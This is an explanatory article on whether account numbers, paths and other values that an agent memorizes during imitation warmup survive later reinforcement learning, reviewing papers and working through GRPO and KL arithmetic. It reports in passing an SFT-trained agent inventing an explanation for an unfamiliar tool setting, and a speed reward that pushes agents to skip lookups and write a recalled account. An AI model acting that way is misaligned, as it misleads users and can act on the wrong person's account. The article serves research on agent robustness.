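# Memorized details from imitation warmup that persist through reinforcement learning

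## How warmup and reinforcement learning train an agent, and what counts as a spurious detail

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a company's database, by writing commands and reading the results. Developers often train agents in two stages. In the first, imitation warmup, the model learns to reproduce recordings of the task done correctly, usually by a stronger model. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

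Besides the procedure, the recordings contain the account numbers, file paths and settings of the machine they were made on, and a model trained to reproduce them can learn those values too. The agent does well as long as the values stay the same, but on another machine it may write the old account number, which may mean nothing there or belong to somebody else. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning removes this behavior, and much of the disagreement comes from the arithmetic of the two training stages.

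In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to export their account and names an output directory. The agent calls `list_accounts()`, finds the account number in the reply, and calls `export(account_id, path)` with that number and directory. The developers have a few thousand demonstrations of this task, but they recorded them all in one sandbox (a practice copy of the system) with a single account, A-1042, and a single output directory, `/srv/demo/out`. Every demonstration therefore ends with an identical `export` call.

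### Imitation warmup

A demonstration is a sequence of observations and actions. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, write the history before the agent's action number t as (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where each o is something the agent received, such as a request or a tool's reply, and each a is something it produced. The model writes an action as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual method of imitation, adjusts the model's weights so that the demonstrated tokens become more probable. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training drives down:

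L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | cₜ)

Here t counts tokens, yₜ is the demonstrated token, cₜ is everything before it, and π is the policy, the model treated as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. A demonstrated token adds 0.01 to the loss if the policy gives it probability 0.99, and about 3 if the probability is 0.05.

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the demonstrated tokens, not on how it computes them. Suppose one policy for the export task copies the account number from the reply to `list_accounts()`, while another writes A-1042 whatever the reply contains. On every demonstration, both produce the same tokens after the same history, so if both give those tokens probability 0.99, they have the same loss. Adding ten thousand more demonstrations from the same sandbox would not change this.

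Li and colleagues show that the gradient on the demonstrated token's score is π(yₜ | cₜ) − 1, so updates are large when the model gives the token a low probability and shrink towards zero as that probability nears one. Once the model predicts A-1042 with near certainty, either by reading it from the prompt or by recalling it from memory, little gradient remains to develop the other route. At first this probably favours reading, since pretrained models are already good at copying from their prompts. But nothing in the loss preserves that ability. Li and colleagues, who work on mathematics and code, point out that a single demonstration can mix essential reasoning with interchangeable wording, formatting habits and the odd error, and that SFT does not separate them.

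Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, have a small model of the choice between memory and reading. They mix two predictors:

f = α·g + (1 − α)·h

In this formula, g predicts from memorized training data, h predicts from the prompt, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on g. In the export task's sandbox, g and h both give A-1042 a probability close to one, so the mixture does too, whatever the value of α. On a customer's machine where the account is B-7719, the mixture gives the right number a probability of about 1 − α. A policy with α = 0.3 would look perfect in the sandbox but write the wrong account in roughly three out of ten calls there.

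Chan and colleagues also tried this on Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where certain people live, including one whose answer was that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. Then they asked where Kaitlyn lives after stating in the prompt that she lives in a different, invented city. The original model always gave the city in the prompt. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized city, and even when it did not, the memorized answer had become more probable. This experiment does follow literal values, but only through fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The training questions also did not include the city, so the model had to memorize it. The export demonstrations put less pressure on the model to memorize, because it can always see the right number.

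### Reinforcement learning, and why warmup comes first

In the second stage the agent produces its own rollouts, each one a complete attempt at a task. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. It collects several rollouts of the same task and gives each a reward r, for instance 1 if the export succeeded and 0 if it failed. The advantage of rollout i is then

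Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose six rollouts give two successes and four failures. The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.47, so each success has an advantage of about +1.41 and each failure about −0.71. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, while a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by moving any token.

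Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Distill Where You Fail* that SFT also amounts to a policy-gradient update, applied to text the teacher wrote, with an advantage of 1 for every token. Warmup therefore raises the probability of A-1042 in every demonstration. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers that probability along with the rest of the rollout that contains A-1042. If every rollout in a group contains A-1042, the group can't be used to compare that number with any other.

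How developers build the groups determines what the rollouts in each group share. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which trains a 9-billion-parameter model to plan for robots, each group consists of six attempts at one task from one initial state. Each round collects 64 groups, or 384 rollouts. The teacher's demonstrations and the reinforcement learning rollouts both use initial states 11 to 44, and the final evaluation uses states 1 to 10. The experiment measures task success and doesn't track any memorized value, but the export task can be set up the same way. If the developers reuse the warmup sandbox for reinforcement learning, the environment is fixed and "write A-1042" keeps earning full reward.

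GRPO also explains why a warmup is useful. If every rollout in a group fails, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail all six rollouts in about 94 percent of groups. At a success rate of 40 percent, that happens in fewer than 5 percent. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) says it starts with demonstrations because reward can only reinforce behavior that sometimes succeeds.

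In an ablation, *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) saved checkpoints at several points during SFT and started a separate reinforcement learning run from each. The experiment compared three ways of representing the task. In runs from the checkpoint at 21 percent of the SFT steps, reward stayed at zero throughout for all three. In runs from the 43 percent checkpoint, reward began to improve for two of them.

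Much of what an agent needs to learn from the warmup is formatting. A rollout with a malformed tool call may be impossible to score, so *MemRetriever* (2026), whose agent searches a long-term memory, uses supervised trajectories to teach well-formed calls and the basics of what each search tool does. NVIDIA's *Training*, a guide for developers, recommends supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for the same purpose, but warns that models trained on a small dataset learn to mimic the answer rather than the process behind it.

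About half of the papers tabulated in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, skip the warmup. A warmup can also use rewards instead of imitation. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the model first trains for 100 steps with a reward for each test its program passes, then with a reward only for passing all of them. This kind of warmup has no demonstrations from which the agent could memorize account numbers, but the agent could still memorize them from a fixed environment.

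The original GRPO objective also subtracts a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and a reference policy, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, so the penalty keeps the agent close to its starting point, including the values it memorized.

For a rough estimate, the account number can be treated as a single token. If the warmed-up model gives A-1042 a probability of 0.99, and reinforcement learning lowers that to 0.5 and moves the rest to the correct number, the divergence at that token is about 1.6. With the coefficient of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, the penalty is about 0.065, which is small compared with advantages of around one.

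Many developers now leave the penalty out. The TRL software library sets β to zero by default, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes this as common practice. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to help exploration, while *Customer-Agent* (2026), on an agent that works through long shopping histories, keeps it to stop the policy from straying too far. So the penalty cannot be the general reason a memorized value would persist. Without it, the policy still starts from the warmed-up weights, but nothing in the objective penalizes moving away from them.

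### Which details are spurious

An agent has to memorize many details, and only some of them are spurious. A spurious detail is a literal value that was correct where the demonstrations were recorded but is not part of the task, such as the number A-1042 or the directory `/srv/demo/out`. A new installation has its own values, and the agent can read the number in the tool's reply and the directory in the user's request. A constant argument can also be spurious, such as a `region` setting that happened to be the same in every recording.

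Other strings are worth memorizing. Standard programs on a Linux machine are in their usual directories, such as `/usr/bin`, and an agent that searched for them every time would waste steps. When Normann and colleagues generated practice environments for an agent that works through a Linux command line, they randomized the strings that realistically vary, including usernames, passwords, key names, file locations and service identifiers, but kept the canonical paths of system programs. A file path can therefore be spurious or worth memorizing, and its form doesn't show which. A useful test is whether the value would change from one installation to the next while the task stayed the same.

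They drew validation values from pools entirely separate from the training pools, so their test was value-disjoint. Their agent went through both training stages, but they measured its success rate and did not trace any single value from the demonstrations onwards.

If the right directory differs between installations but appears nowhere in the request or in any tool's reply, an agent that falls back on `/srv/demo/out` may be making the best guess it can. Its failure comes from missing information. An error is evidence that the agent memorized a value instead of reading it only if the correct value was available when the agent wrote the wrong one.

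Tool names and formats need separate treatment because they belong to the interface, which developers teach on purpose. For the `export` tool, the interface includes its name, the order of its arguments and the syntax of the call. Yet many experiments on agent robustness change the interface. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 kinds of disturbance, including typing errors in the request, reworded tool descriptions, decoy tools with the same name as the right one, and error messages in place of a tool's first reply. None replaces a value the agent saw throughout training with a new one it must read. The paper's training recipe also applies GRPO directly to an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, without an imitation warmup.

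An agent might handle a renamed `export` well and still write A-1042, or fail with the new name but copy the number correctly. Results on renaming are therefore only indirectly relevant to memorized values.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization randomizes the incidental properties of the training environment in each episode, so the agent can't rely on any single value. For the export agent, each episode would have a new account number and directory. Copying the number from the reply would then always be right, while writing "A-1042" would almost always be wrong. Both warmup and reinforcement learning would therefore favor copying, provided the demonstrations vary as well as the rollouts.

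The method comes from robotics, where it was developed because simulators do not look or behave like the real world. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. They varied the textures, the lighting, the camera's position and angle, and the number and shape of distracting objects in each image, without trying to make the images realistic. On 480 real webcam photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. They trained the detector with supervised learning, without a reward or an agent.

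*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 that the parts of a simulator with no basis in reality should be randomized completely, and the parts with a basis in reality only slightly. Jakobi's distinction is close to the one between account numbers and system paths.

Randomization protects only against reliance on what it varies. Tobin and colleagues kept the table height fixed because they were estimating positions from a single uncalibrated camera, so the network got no practice with other heights. *D²-VLA* (2026), which studies robots that must remember what they saw earlier, varies details such as the colour of a cue or the lane an object travels in, but camera settings and some layouts can stay the same. It cautions that this reduces particular correlations but does not establish that no other cues remain.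 An export agent that sees a new account number in every episode but always the same path, `/srv/demo/out`, can still memorize the path.

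## The view that reinforcement learning removes memorized details

An agent can earn a high reward without repeating any demonstration, so many researchers expect reinforcement learning to weaken what the agent memorized during imitation warmup and to favor methods that work in more situations. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, gave this claim its modern form by training a model on two tasks and then changing the tasks' rules.

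### Changed rules in a card game and a navigation task

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value once and equals 24. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and during testing they counted as 11, 12 and 13.

In the navigation task, the model follows a written route through city streets. During training it turned by naming a compass direction, as in `turn_direction(northwest)`. The test prompt offered only left, right, slightly left and slightly right. Both tasks had a text version and an image version. For the image versions, Chu and colleagues also ran tests that kept the rules but changed the appearance, from black suits to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

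Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision, a model with 11 billion parameters, with SFT. From that checkpoint they trained one copy with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The initial SFT was therefore a warmup for the reinforcement learning copy. The table gives performance under the changed conditions, in percent.

| Test | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
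|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT lowered the model's performance in all six tests, while reinforcement learning raised it. The reinforcement learning copy was never trained on the new rules. Its training prompts always counted face cards as 10, so the reward never penalized assuming 10, yet it performed better with other values. This is the strongest point in the view's favor, because it suggests reinforcement learning can help even in a fixed environment.

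The result is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning *removes* a habit. At the shared checkpoint, the text navigator already got 80.8 percent of its steps right with the unfamiliar directions, so the warmup had left little habit to remove. Further SFT created one, but reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint did not. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the habit that SFT created to training prompts that never varied.

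The card results are also hard to interpret. Every test hand included a face card, so the model had to calculate with numbers above 10 that it had not seen in training, and some failures may be arithmetic errors. In the paper's sample test prompts, one line gives the new card values, but the output instructions still count face cards as 10. If the real tests used that wording, a model that answered with 10 may have been following the instructions. The figures for the navigation tests with new directions count single steps. With images, neither copy completed more than 1 percent of whole routes.

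Chu and colleagues tested removal once. They continued SFT until the image-based navigator got fewer than 1 percent of its steps right with the new directions, then applied reinforcement learning, but performance did not recover. In the failure they show, the prompt allows only left and right turns, but the model answers `turn_direction(northwest)`. The written route included "turn right to face northwest", so the model could have copied the word from the prompt while following the old rule about which words count as turns. The permitted directions are part of the interface, so this case is similar to a memorized account number but not an example of one.

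### Recovery after a longer warmup

Between the lightly trained checkpoint, where reinforcement learning helped, and the overtrained one, where it did not, there must be a boundary. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, looked for it by saving checkpoints throughout SFT on the same card game and starting a separate reinforcement learning run from each. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning conditions unlike those in training.)

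With the Llama model, accuracy under the new card values peaked early, at checkpoint 140, then declined while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy, but only when it started from checkpoints between 420 and 1200, and it generally did not exceed the early peak. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage (2025)* describes the same pattern and adds that the recovery somewhat reduces accuracy on the original task.

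Within the range where recovery worked, the model earned a positive reward in roughly 40 to 80 percent of its attempts. Jin and colleagues argue that the algorithm needs this mix of good and bad outcomes to produce stable, informative updates. If that reward range applied to the export task, an agent that had mastered its sandbox would already be above it, because nearly all of its rollouts would succeed, with A-1042 in every one.

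They found a similar partial recovery after general training in mathematics and reasoning. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score on six benchmarks outside the training material fell from 55.3 to 51.1 as SFT went on, and reinforcement learning raised it to 54.6. One of the six, IFEval, tests whether a model follows explicit instructions in its prompt, which is probably the closest of the six skills to reading a value from the prompt. The IFEval score fell from 61.4 to 52.1, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 52.3.

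Recovery can be far more complete when the warmup teaches something that lowers reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They inserted mistakes into these demonstrations, such as a wrong operator, a random number or a missing step, and carried each mistake through the calculation. They varied the type and amount of corruption across 361 versions of the training set.

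As the damaged share rose from zero to 100 percent, average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6 to 13.8 percent. GRPO then brought the model to about 60 percent at every level of damage, on average within half a point of the result after a clean warmup. After a warmup on eight three-line examples with nonsensical sums, such as "655 + 115 = 26", GRPO reached 69.3 percent. Without any warmup, it reached 35 percent. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the layout of an answer and that the reasoning comes from reinforcement learning alone.

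This experiment runs both stages in the right order, but a model loses reward for reproducing a wrong operator, whereas an agent loses none for writing A-1042 in its original sandbox. The inserted mistakes also differed from problem to problem, so there was no single value to memorize, and the accuracy figures do not show whether any particular mistake persisted through GRPO.

*MEMENTO* (2026) comes somewhat closer, though it tracks a habit rather than a value. Its agent works through long texts and can compact its context by replacing earlier material with a note. After SFT, it did so more than four times as often as the same model without SFT. Reinforcement learning cut the rate to around 0.15 within about 20 training steps, but the rate then rose slowly. When reinforcement learning started without a warmup, compaction dropped almost to zero and stayed there. The warmup therefore still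 affected the agent's behavior after reinforcement learning had quickly reduced the habit. The remaining habit was useful here, since SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 8.8 points.

### Renamed tools, forbidden tools and changed values

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to agents that call tools. In their OpenAgent setting, a model answers questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools that look up information such as coordinates, phone numbers and ticket prices. They replaced all place names and phone numbers with made-up ones and used different places for training and testing, so an agent could not answer from remembered facts. Some tools also took an argument called `mode` whose value never changed in training, which makes it a possible spurious detail.

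Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained on 6,050 samples and tested on 880. One copy had 800 steps of SFT. The other had 280 steps of GRPO, with a reward weighted 80 percent toward a correct answer and 20 percent toward correct formatting. On the unchanged test, the original model scored 29 percent, the SFT copy 82 percent and the GRPO copy 91 percent.

Lv and colleagues mention no SFT warmup in their description of the GRPO run, and they distinguish their two methods from hybrid ones that start reinforcement learning from an SFT model. The study therefore compares SFT and reinforcement learning as alternatives and does not test what reinforcement learning does to an agent that has already memorized something.

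They then changed one tool at a time. Each figure in the table is the percentage of an agent's normal accuracy that it kept at the last checkpoint. The three figures in each cell are for changes to the distance, coordinates and adult ticket price tools, in that order. The price factor row covers the adult and child price tools.

| Change at test | SFT agent | Reinforcement learning agent |
|---|---|---|
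| Synonym as the tool's name | 99, 92, 95 | 100, 100, 96 |
| Small addition to the name | 99, 99, 81 | 100, 98, 100 |
| Random string as the name | 73, 83, 81 | 96, 100, 87 |
| Familiar tool forbidden for its old use | 63, 69, 50 | 75, 80, 70 |
| Error message names a replacement tool | 71, 79, 59 | 97, 99, 97 |
| Error message announces a new value | 71, 71, 68 | 75, 100, 100 |
| New price factor in the tool's description | 84, 93 | 101, 101 |

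These percentages cover all 880 questions, including those that do not need the altered tool, so they understate the effect on the questions that do.

The first five rows concern the interface. To forbid a tool, Lv and colleagues kept its name but rewrote its description. The distance tool, for example, now returned one constant distance for testing the connection, and a new tool did the old job. The SFT agent called the old tool at rates of 22.0 for distance, 7.6 for coordinates and 23.4 for adult prices. The rates were 6.4, 0.1 and 4.8 for the reinforcement learning agent and 7.9, 1.7 and 1.6 for the original model, so most of the SFT agent's tendency to call tools with familiar names came from SFT. Reinforcement learning mostly avoided creating this tendency, which is different from removing an existing one.

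The last two rows are closer to memorized values. In a printed example, the agent calls the distance tool with mode 2 and is told that the tool now requires mode 3. The reinforcement learning agent repeats the call with mode 3. The SFT agent mentions the change, makes up an explanation of what mode 3 means and looks up a phone number instead.

Lv and colleagues scored each agent from 0 to 1 on how promptly it adapted, with 1 for an agent that adapted after a single failed call. Across the three tools, the SFT agent scored 0, 0 and 0.04, and the reinforcement learning agent scored 1.00, 0.86 and 1.00. But the new value appeared only in the error message, so the first call with the old value was not a mistake. The test therefore shows whether an agent accepts a correction, but not whether it would have read the right value without one.

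The change in price factor does test whether the agent reads the tool descriptions. In training, the adult price tool returned half the original price and the child price tool returned a fifth. At test time, both tools' descriptions gave a factor of one tenth, which the agent could see before it acted. The reinforcement learning agent performed no worse with the new factor.

The SFT agent lost some accuracy, and one of its errors shows how a memorized constant can affect a calculation. Given a discounted price of 18.8, it correctly wrote that the discount was 0.1 but then calculated 18.8 / 0.1 as 94.0, which is the answer for a factor of 0.2, one of the two factors from training. It then added the correct answer, 188, in parentheses.

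Reinforcement learning in a fixed environment does not necessarily teach an agent to recall a constant that its prompt also states. The original model could presumably already read such values from the prompt, and GRPO preserved that ability. The study did not include an agent that already recalled the constant after warmup.

Lv and colleagues also swapped the simulated distance tool for a live mapping service, retrained both agents and saw the same patterns. They propose a remedy called PAFT, which adds altered examples to the demonstrations.

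### Why exploration could correct a memorized pattern

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of the difference in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They treat planning as finding a path through a network of nodes. The model receives a start and a target and must list the nodes in between, moving only along existing connections. For an agent, a node could be a tool call, and a path could be a valid sequence of calls.

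Their main assumption is that the model's prediction of the next node depends only on the target i and the current node j. Let N(i, j, k) be the number of times the demonstrations move from j to k on the way to i. The best solution for SFT then gives node k the probability

P(k | i, j) = N(i, j, k) / Σₖ′ N(i, j, k′)

where the sum runs over all possible next nodes. If three quarters of the demonstrations that pass through j on the way to i continue to k, the model goes to k with probability 0.75. It has stored how often things occurred together. It does not combine separate paths to work out a connection that no demonstration shows, and if a pair of target and current node never occurs in the data, any prediction fits equally well.

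Wang and colleagues then consider policy gradient, the basic method behind GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise. Without a KL penalty, its loss equals the SFT loss on the correct paths the model has just produced. The advantage of reinforcement learning must therefore come from the data. By exploring, the model finds correct paths that were missing from the demonstrations and trains on them. For the starts and targets in training, the probability of a wrong path falls towards zero.

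They checked this with a small one-layer transformer on a network of 100 nodes. Starting from one SFT model, they gave one copy more SFT and others policy gradient training. Accuracy on unseen pairs of start and target nodes fell steadily with more SFT and rose with policy gradient training. Without the KL penalty, however, the model gradually settled on a single path for each pair, and after that its accuracy on new pairs declined too.

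The theory also roughly shows how a memorized account number could disappear. Suppose the warmed-up export agent gives A-1042 a probability of 0.99 and the correct number 0.01, in an environment where A-1042 now fails. Wang and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty of weight λ, the final probability of each surviving option is proportional to its starting probability times exp(p/λ), where p is the chance that the option leads to success. Here p is 1 for the correct number and 0 for A-1042. The correct number's final probability is above 99 percent at λ = 0.1, but only about 7 percent at λ = 0.5. With a small penalty, a few lucky rollouts would be enough to start replacing A-1042.

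All this depends on A-1042 failing during reinforcement learning, which it never does in the original sandbox. Also, under the theory's main assumption, predictions depend only on the target and the current node, so the model cannot copy a number from a tool's earlier reply. The theory explains how exploration corrects a wrong step, but it does not cover whether an agent will switch from remembering a value to reading it, which is the choice that matters most for the export task.

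### Where the reinforcement learning agent also fails

The OpenAgent results are some of the best evidence against the broad form of this view. The reinforcement learning agent's lead over the SFT agent shrinks when it gets no explanation of what went wrong. When a tool returned an empty result without explanation, the reinforcement learning agent kept 76, 75 and 55 percent of its accuracy for the three tools, compared with 70, 76 and 56 percent for the SFT agent. A wrong account number may also fail to trigger a helpful error message.

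The agent's robustness also declined with training. With the distance tool forbidden, it kept 92 percent of its normal accuracy at step 40 and 75 percent at step 280. That comparison overstates the decline, because the agent's raw accuracy on this test rose from 50 to 68 percent while its accuracy on the unchanged test rose faster. But in the test that announced a new value for the distance tool, raw accuracy fell from 79 percent at step 160 to 69 percent at step 280. The agent still adopted the new value immediately, so reuse of the old one cannot explain the drop.

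Both agents kept only 48 percent of their normal accuracy when Lv and colleagues reversed the order in which the tools depend on one another. In training, for instance, the agents used a place's name to find its coordinates, and the coordinates to find its phone number. At test, the tools worked in the opposite direction. Both agents often acted as if the old order still applied, even though the tool descriptions explained the new one.

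The original model, with no training on these tasks, kept 69 percent, and so did the reinforcement learning agent at step 40. The agent saw no demonstrations of the old order, so it most likely learned to follow that order from its own successful rollouts, in an environment where the order never changed.

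## The view that reinforcement learning keeps whatever the reward does not penalize

The old tool order worked in every OpenAgent training episode, so no rollout lost reward by following it. Researchers who expect memorized details to survive reinforcement learning base their argument on cases like this. Reinforcement learning changes a policy by favoring rollouts with higher reward, so a habit that never lowers reward should stay about as common as it was after the warmup. The support for this view is mostly mathematical. The supporting experiments track writing habits, hints and problem-solving strategies, and none tracks an account number or file path through both the warmup and reinforcement learning.

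In the export task's original sandbox, an agent that reads the account number and one that recalls it from the demonstrations both write A-1042 and earn a reward of 1.

### Equal rewards leave the odds unchanged

With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal end point of reinforcement learning has the same form as Wang and colleagues' result for a number that fails. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write it for any response:

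q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, R its reward and p₀ the reference policy. Li and Liu use the pretrained model as p₀, but the algebra is the same for a model that has been through warmup. For a number that works, the useful step is to compare the two methods directly:

log(q_recall / q_read) = log(p_recall / p_read) + (R_recall − R_read) / β

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero for every β. An agent that recalls the number 99 times as often as it reads it after warmup will still have odds of 99:1 at the optimum. Training can make the agent more successful overall by taking probability away from malformed calls, but this raises the probabilities of recalling and reading by the same factor.

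The formula assigns probabilities to texts, so it distinguishes reading the account ID from recalling it only when the two produce different texts, for example when the recalling agent skips `list_accounts()`. An agent might instead make that call out of habit, ignore the reply and write A-1042 from memory. Its transcript would then be identical to a reading agent's, with the same reward and the same KL penalty. In Chan and colleagues' mixture of memory and prompt, changing the weight on memory from 0.3 to 0.9 would barely change the objective.

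Without a KL penalty, training can change the odds of a memorized detail, but probably in the wrong direction, by favoring details that were already likely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In this model, training with a very small KL penalty preserves the agent's starting preferences among the strategies that work, while training with no penalty makes the policy collapse onto whichever working strategy was most likely at the start.

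The basic policy gradient shows why. When a policy chooses directly among a few options, each update changes the score of option z in proportion to π(z) · (R_z − R̄), where R_z is the reward for that option and R̄ is the average reward. Suppose the agent recalls with probability 0.90, reads with probability 0.05 and makes a malformed call with probability 0.05. If recalling and reading each earn a reward of 1 and a malformed call earns 0, the average reward is 0.95. The score for recalling then rises in proportion to 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the score for reading in proportion to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Recalling gains 18 times as much because the agent already does it 18 times as often. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a study of how the starting checkpoint shapes later training, uses the term "rich-get-richer" for dynamics of this sort.

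Cheng and colleagues also looked for such narrowing in practice by training Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. They compared 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question the original model used three strategies, and after training all 16 responses used the same one.

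The narrowing was incomplete. About 13 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 responses to the same question, so some rare strategies must have become more common. This experiment had no imitation warmup, and a strategy such as binary search is very different from a memorized constant.

### A token that every rollout shares gets no net push

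The optimum describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. GRPO's individual updates point to the same conclusion. Suppose six rollouts all write A-1042 after exactly the same text, and four of them then fail because they write the output directory incorrectly. The two successes each have an advantage of +1.41 and the four failures −0.71. Their combined effect on the account number is

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(A-1042 | c) = ∇ log π(A-1042 | c) · Σᵢ Aᵢ = 0

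where c is the shared context and ∇ marks the change in the weights that would make the token more probable. Advantages are differences from the group's mean, so they always add up to zero. The update teaches the agent something about directories and nothing about account numbers.

This cancellation requires that the text before the number be identical across rollouts, that clipping has not taken effect, and that every rollout carries equal weight. The original GRPO loss breaks the last condition because it divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If the two successes are 400 tokens long and the four failures are 800, each token in a success counts for more, and the update slightly raises the probability of A-1042. If the failures are shorter than the successes, the update lowers it.

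The same arithmetic applies to a serious flaw if every rollout has it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that when every response in a group is equally unsafe, the reward provides no gradient and only the KL term acts. In its experiments, GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts and began to learn only with 1,000. The paper does not report how many groups had equal rewards, so this explanation is consistent with the result but untested. The KL term would not help the export agent either, because it pulls the policy back towards the warmed-up model.

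Some of the best practical evidence comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a large open-weight model. The developers wanted to predict, from the checkpoint after SFT, which behaviors would grow during GRPO. They borrowed an equation from population genetics:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

L is the log-odds of a behavior, π is the share of rollouts that show it, and κη is a learning constant for the training recipe. The quantity g measures how far the behavior's rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. A behavior becomes more common when g is positive, becomes less common when g is negative, and stays "frozen" at the rate SFT gave it when g is close to zero.

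Reflection AI fitted the constant on one run and reused it. A related equation predicted reward gains across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler estimate based on the best of several attempts. For individual behaviors, Reflection AI claims only that the equation predicted whether a given misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The developers used such predictions to suppress habits like unnecessary formatting. They also tracked habits from SFT through reinforcement learning, but a tendency to use templates is not a literal value, and the prompt contained no correct alternative for the model to read.

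### When recalling earns more than reading

An agent that already knows the account number can skip `list_accounts()` and finish sooner, so a reward that favors speed also favors recalling the number. If each tool call lowers the reward by 0.05, a successful export earns 0.95 with one call and 0.90 with two. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds in favor of recalling by about 1.65, from 99:1 to 163:1.

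GRPO's normalization can make the effect much larger. When nothing else varies within a group, even a tiny penalty on tool calls trains the agent to stop looking things up. Suppose that in a group of eight successful rollouts, seven recall the number and one reads it. The rewards differ by only 0.05, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also small. The reading rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and each recalling rollout gets +0.38. The advantages would be the same if the reading rollout had failed completely.

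### Slow discovery with twenty account numbers

The developers could make recall fail in most tasks by drawing each task's account number from a pool of 20 that includes A-1042, with all eight rollouts in a group getting the same number. Reading the number would always work, while recalling A-1042 would work in one task out of 20, so the average reward gap would be 0.95.

At the optimum, this gap changes the odds by a factor of about 13,400 when β = 0.1, which turns 99:1 in favor of recalling into roughly 1:135. When β = 1, the factor is only 2.6, and the odds still favor recalling by about 38:1. A strong KL penalty could therefore preserve a habit that fails 19 times out of 20.

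These figures assume that the agent chooses a method before it knows which account it has. If it chooses afterwards, the gap is 1 for nineteen of the accounts and 0 for A-1042, where recalling does no harm. At β = 0.1, the odds become about 1:222 for the nineteen and stay at 99:1 for A-1042. The formula also uses raw rewards, but GRPO rescales them, so a given β in the formula is not exactly equivalent to the same β in a GRPO run.

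Getting close to the optimum is harder because GRPO can learn only from rollouts that the agent produces. If the agent reads with probability 0.01, a group of eight rollouts has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 percent, chance of including at least one in which it reads. The last column of the table assumes 64 groups per round of training, as in *AgenticRoboRL*.

| Probability of reading | Groups with a reading rollout | Such groups per round |
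|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 36 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.5 |

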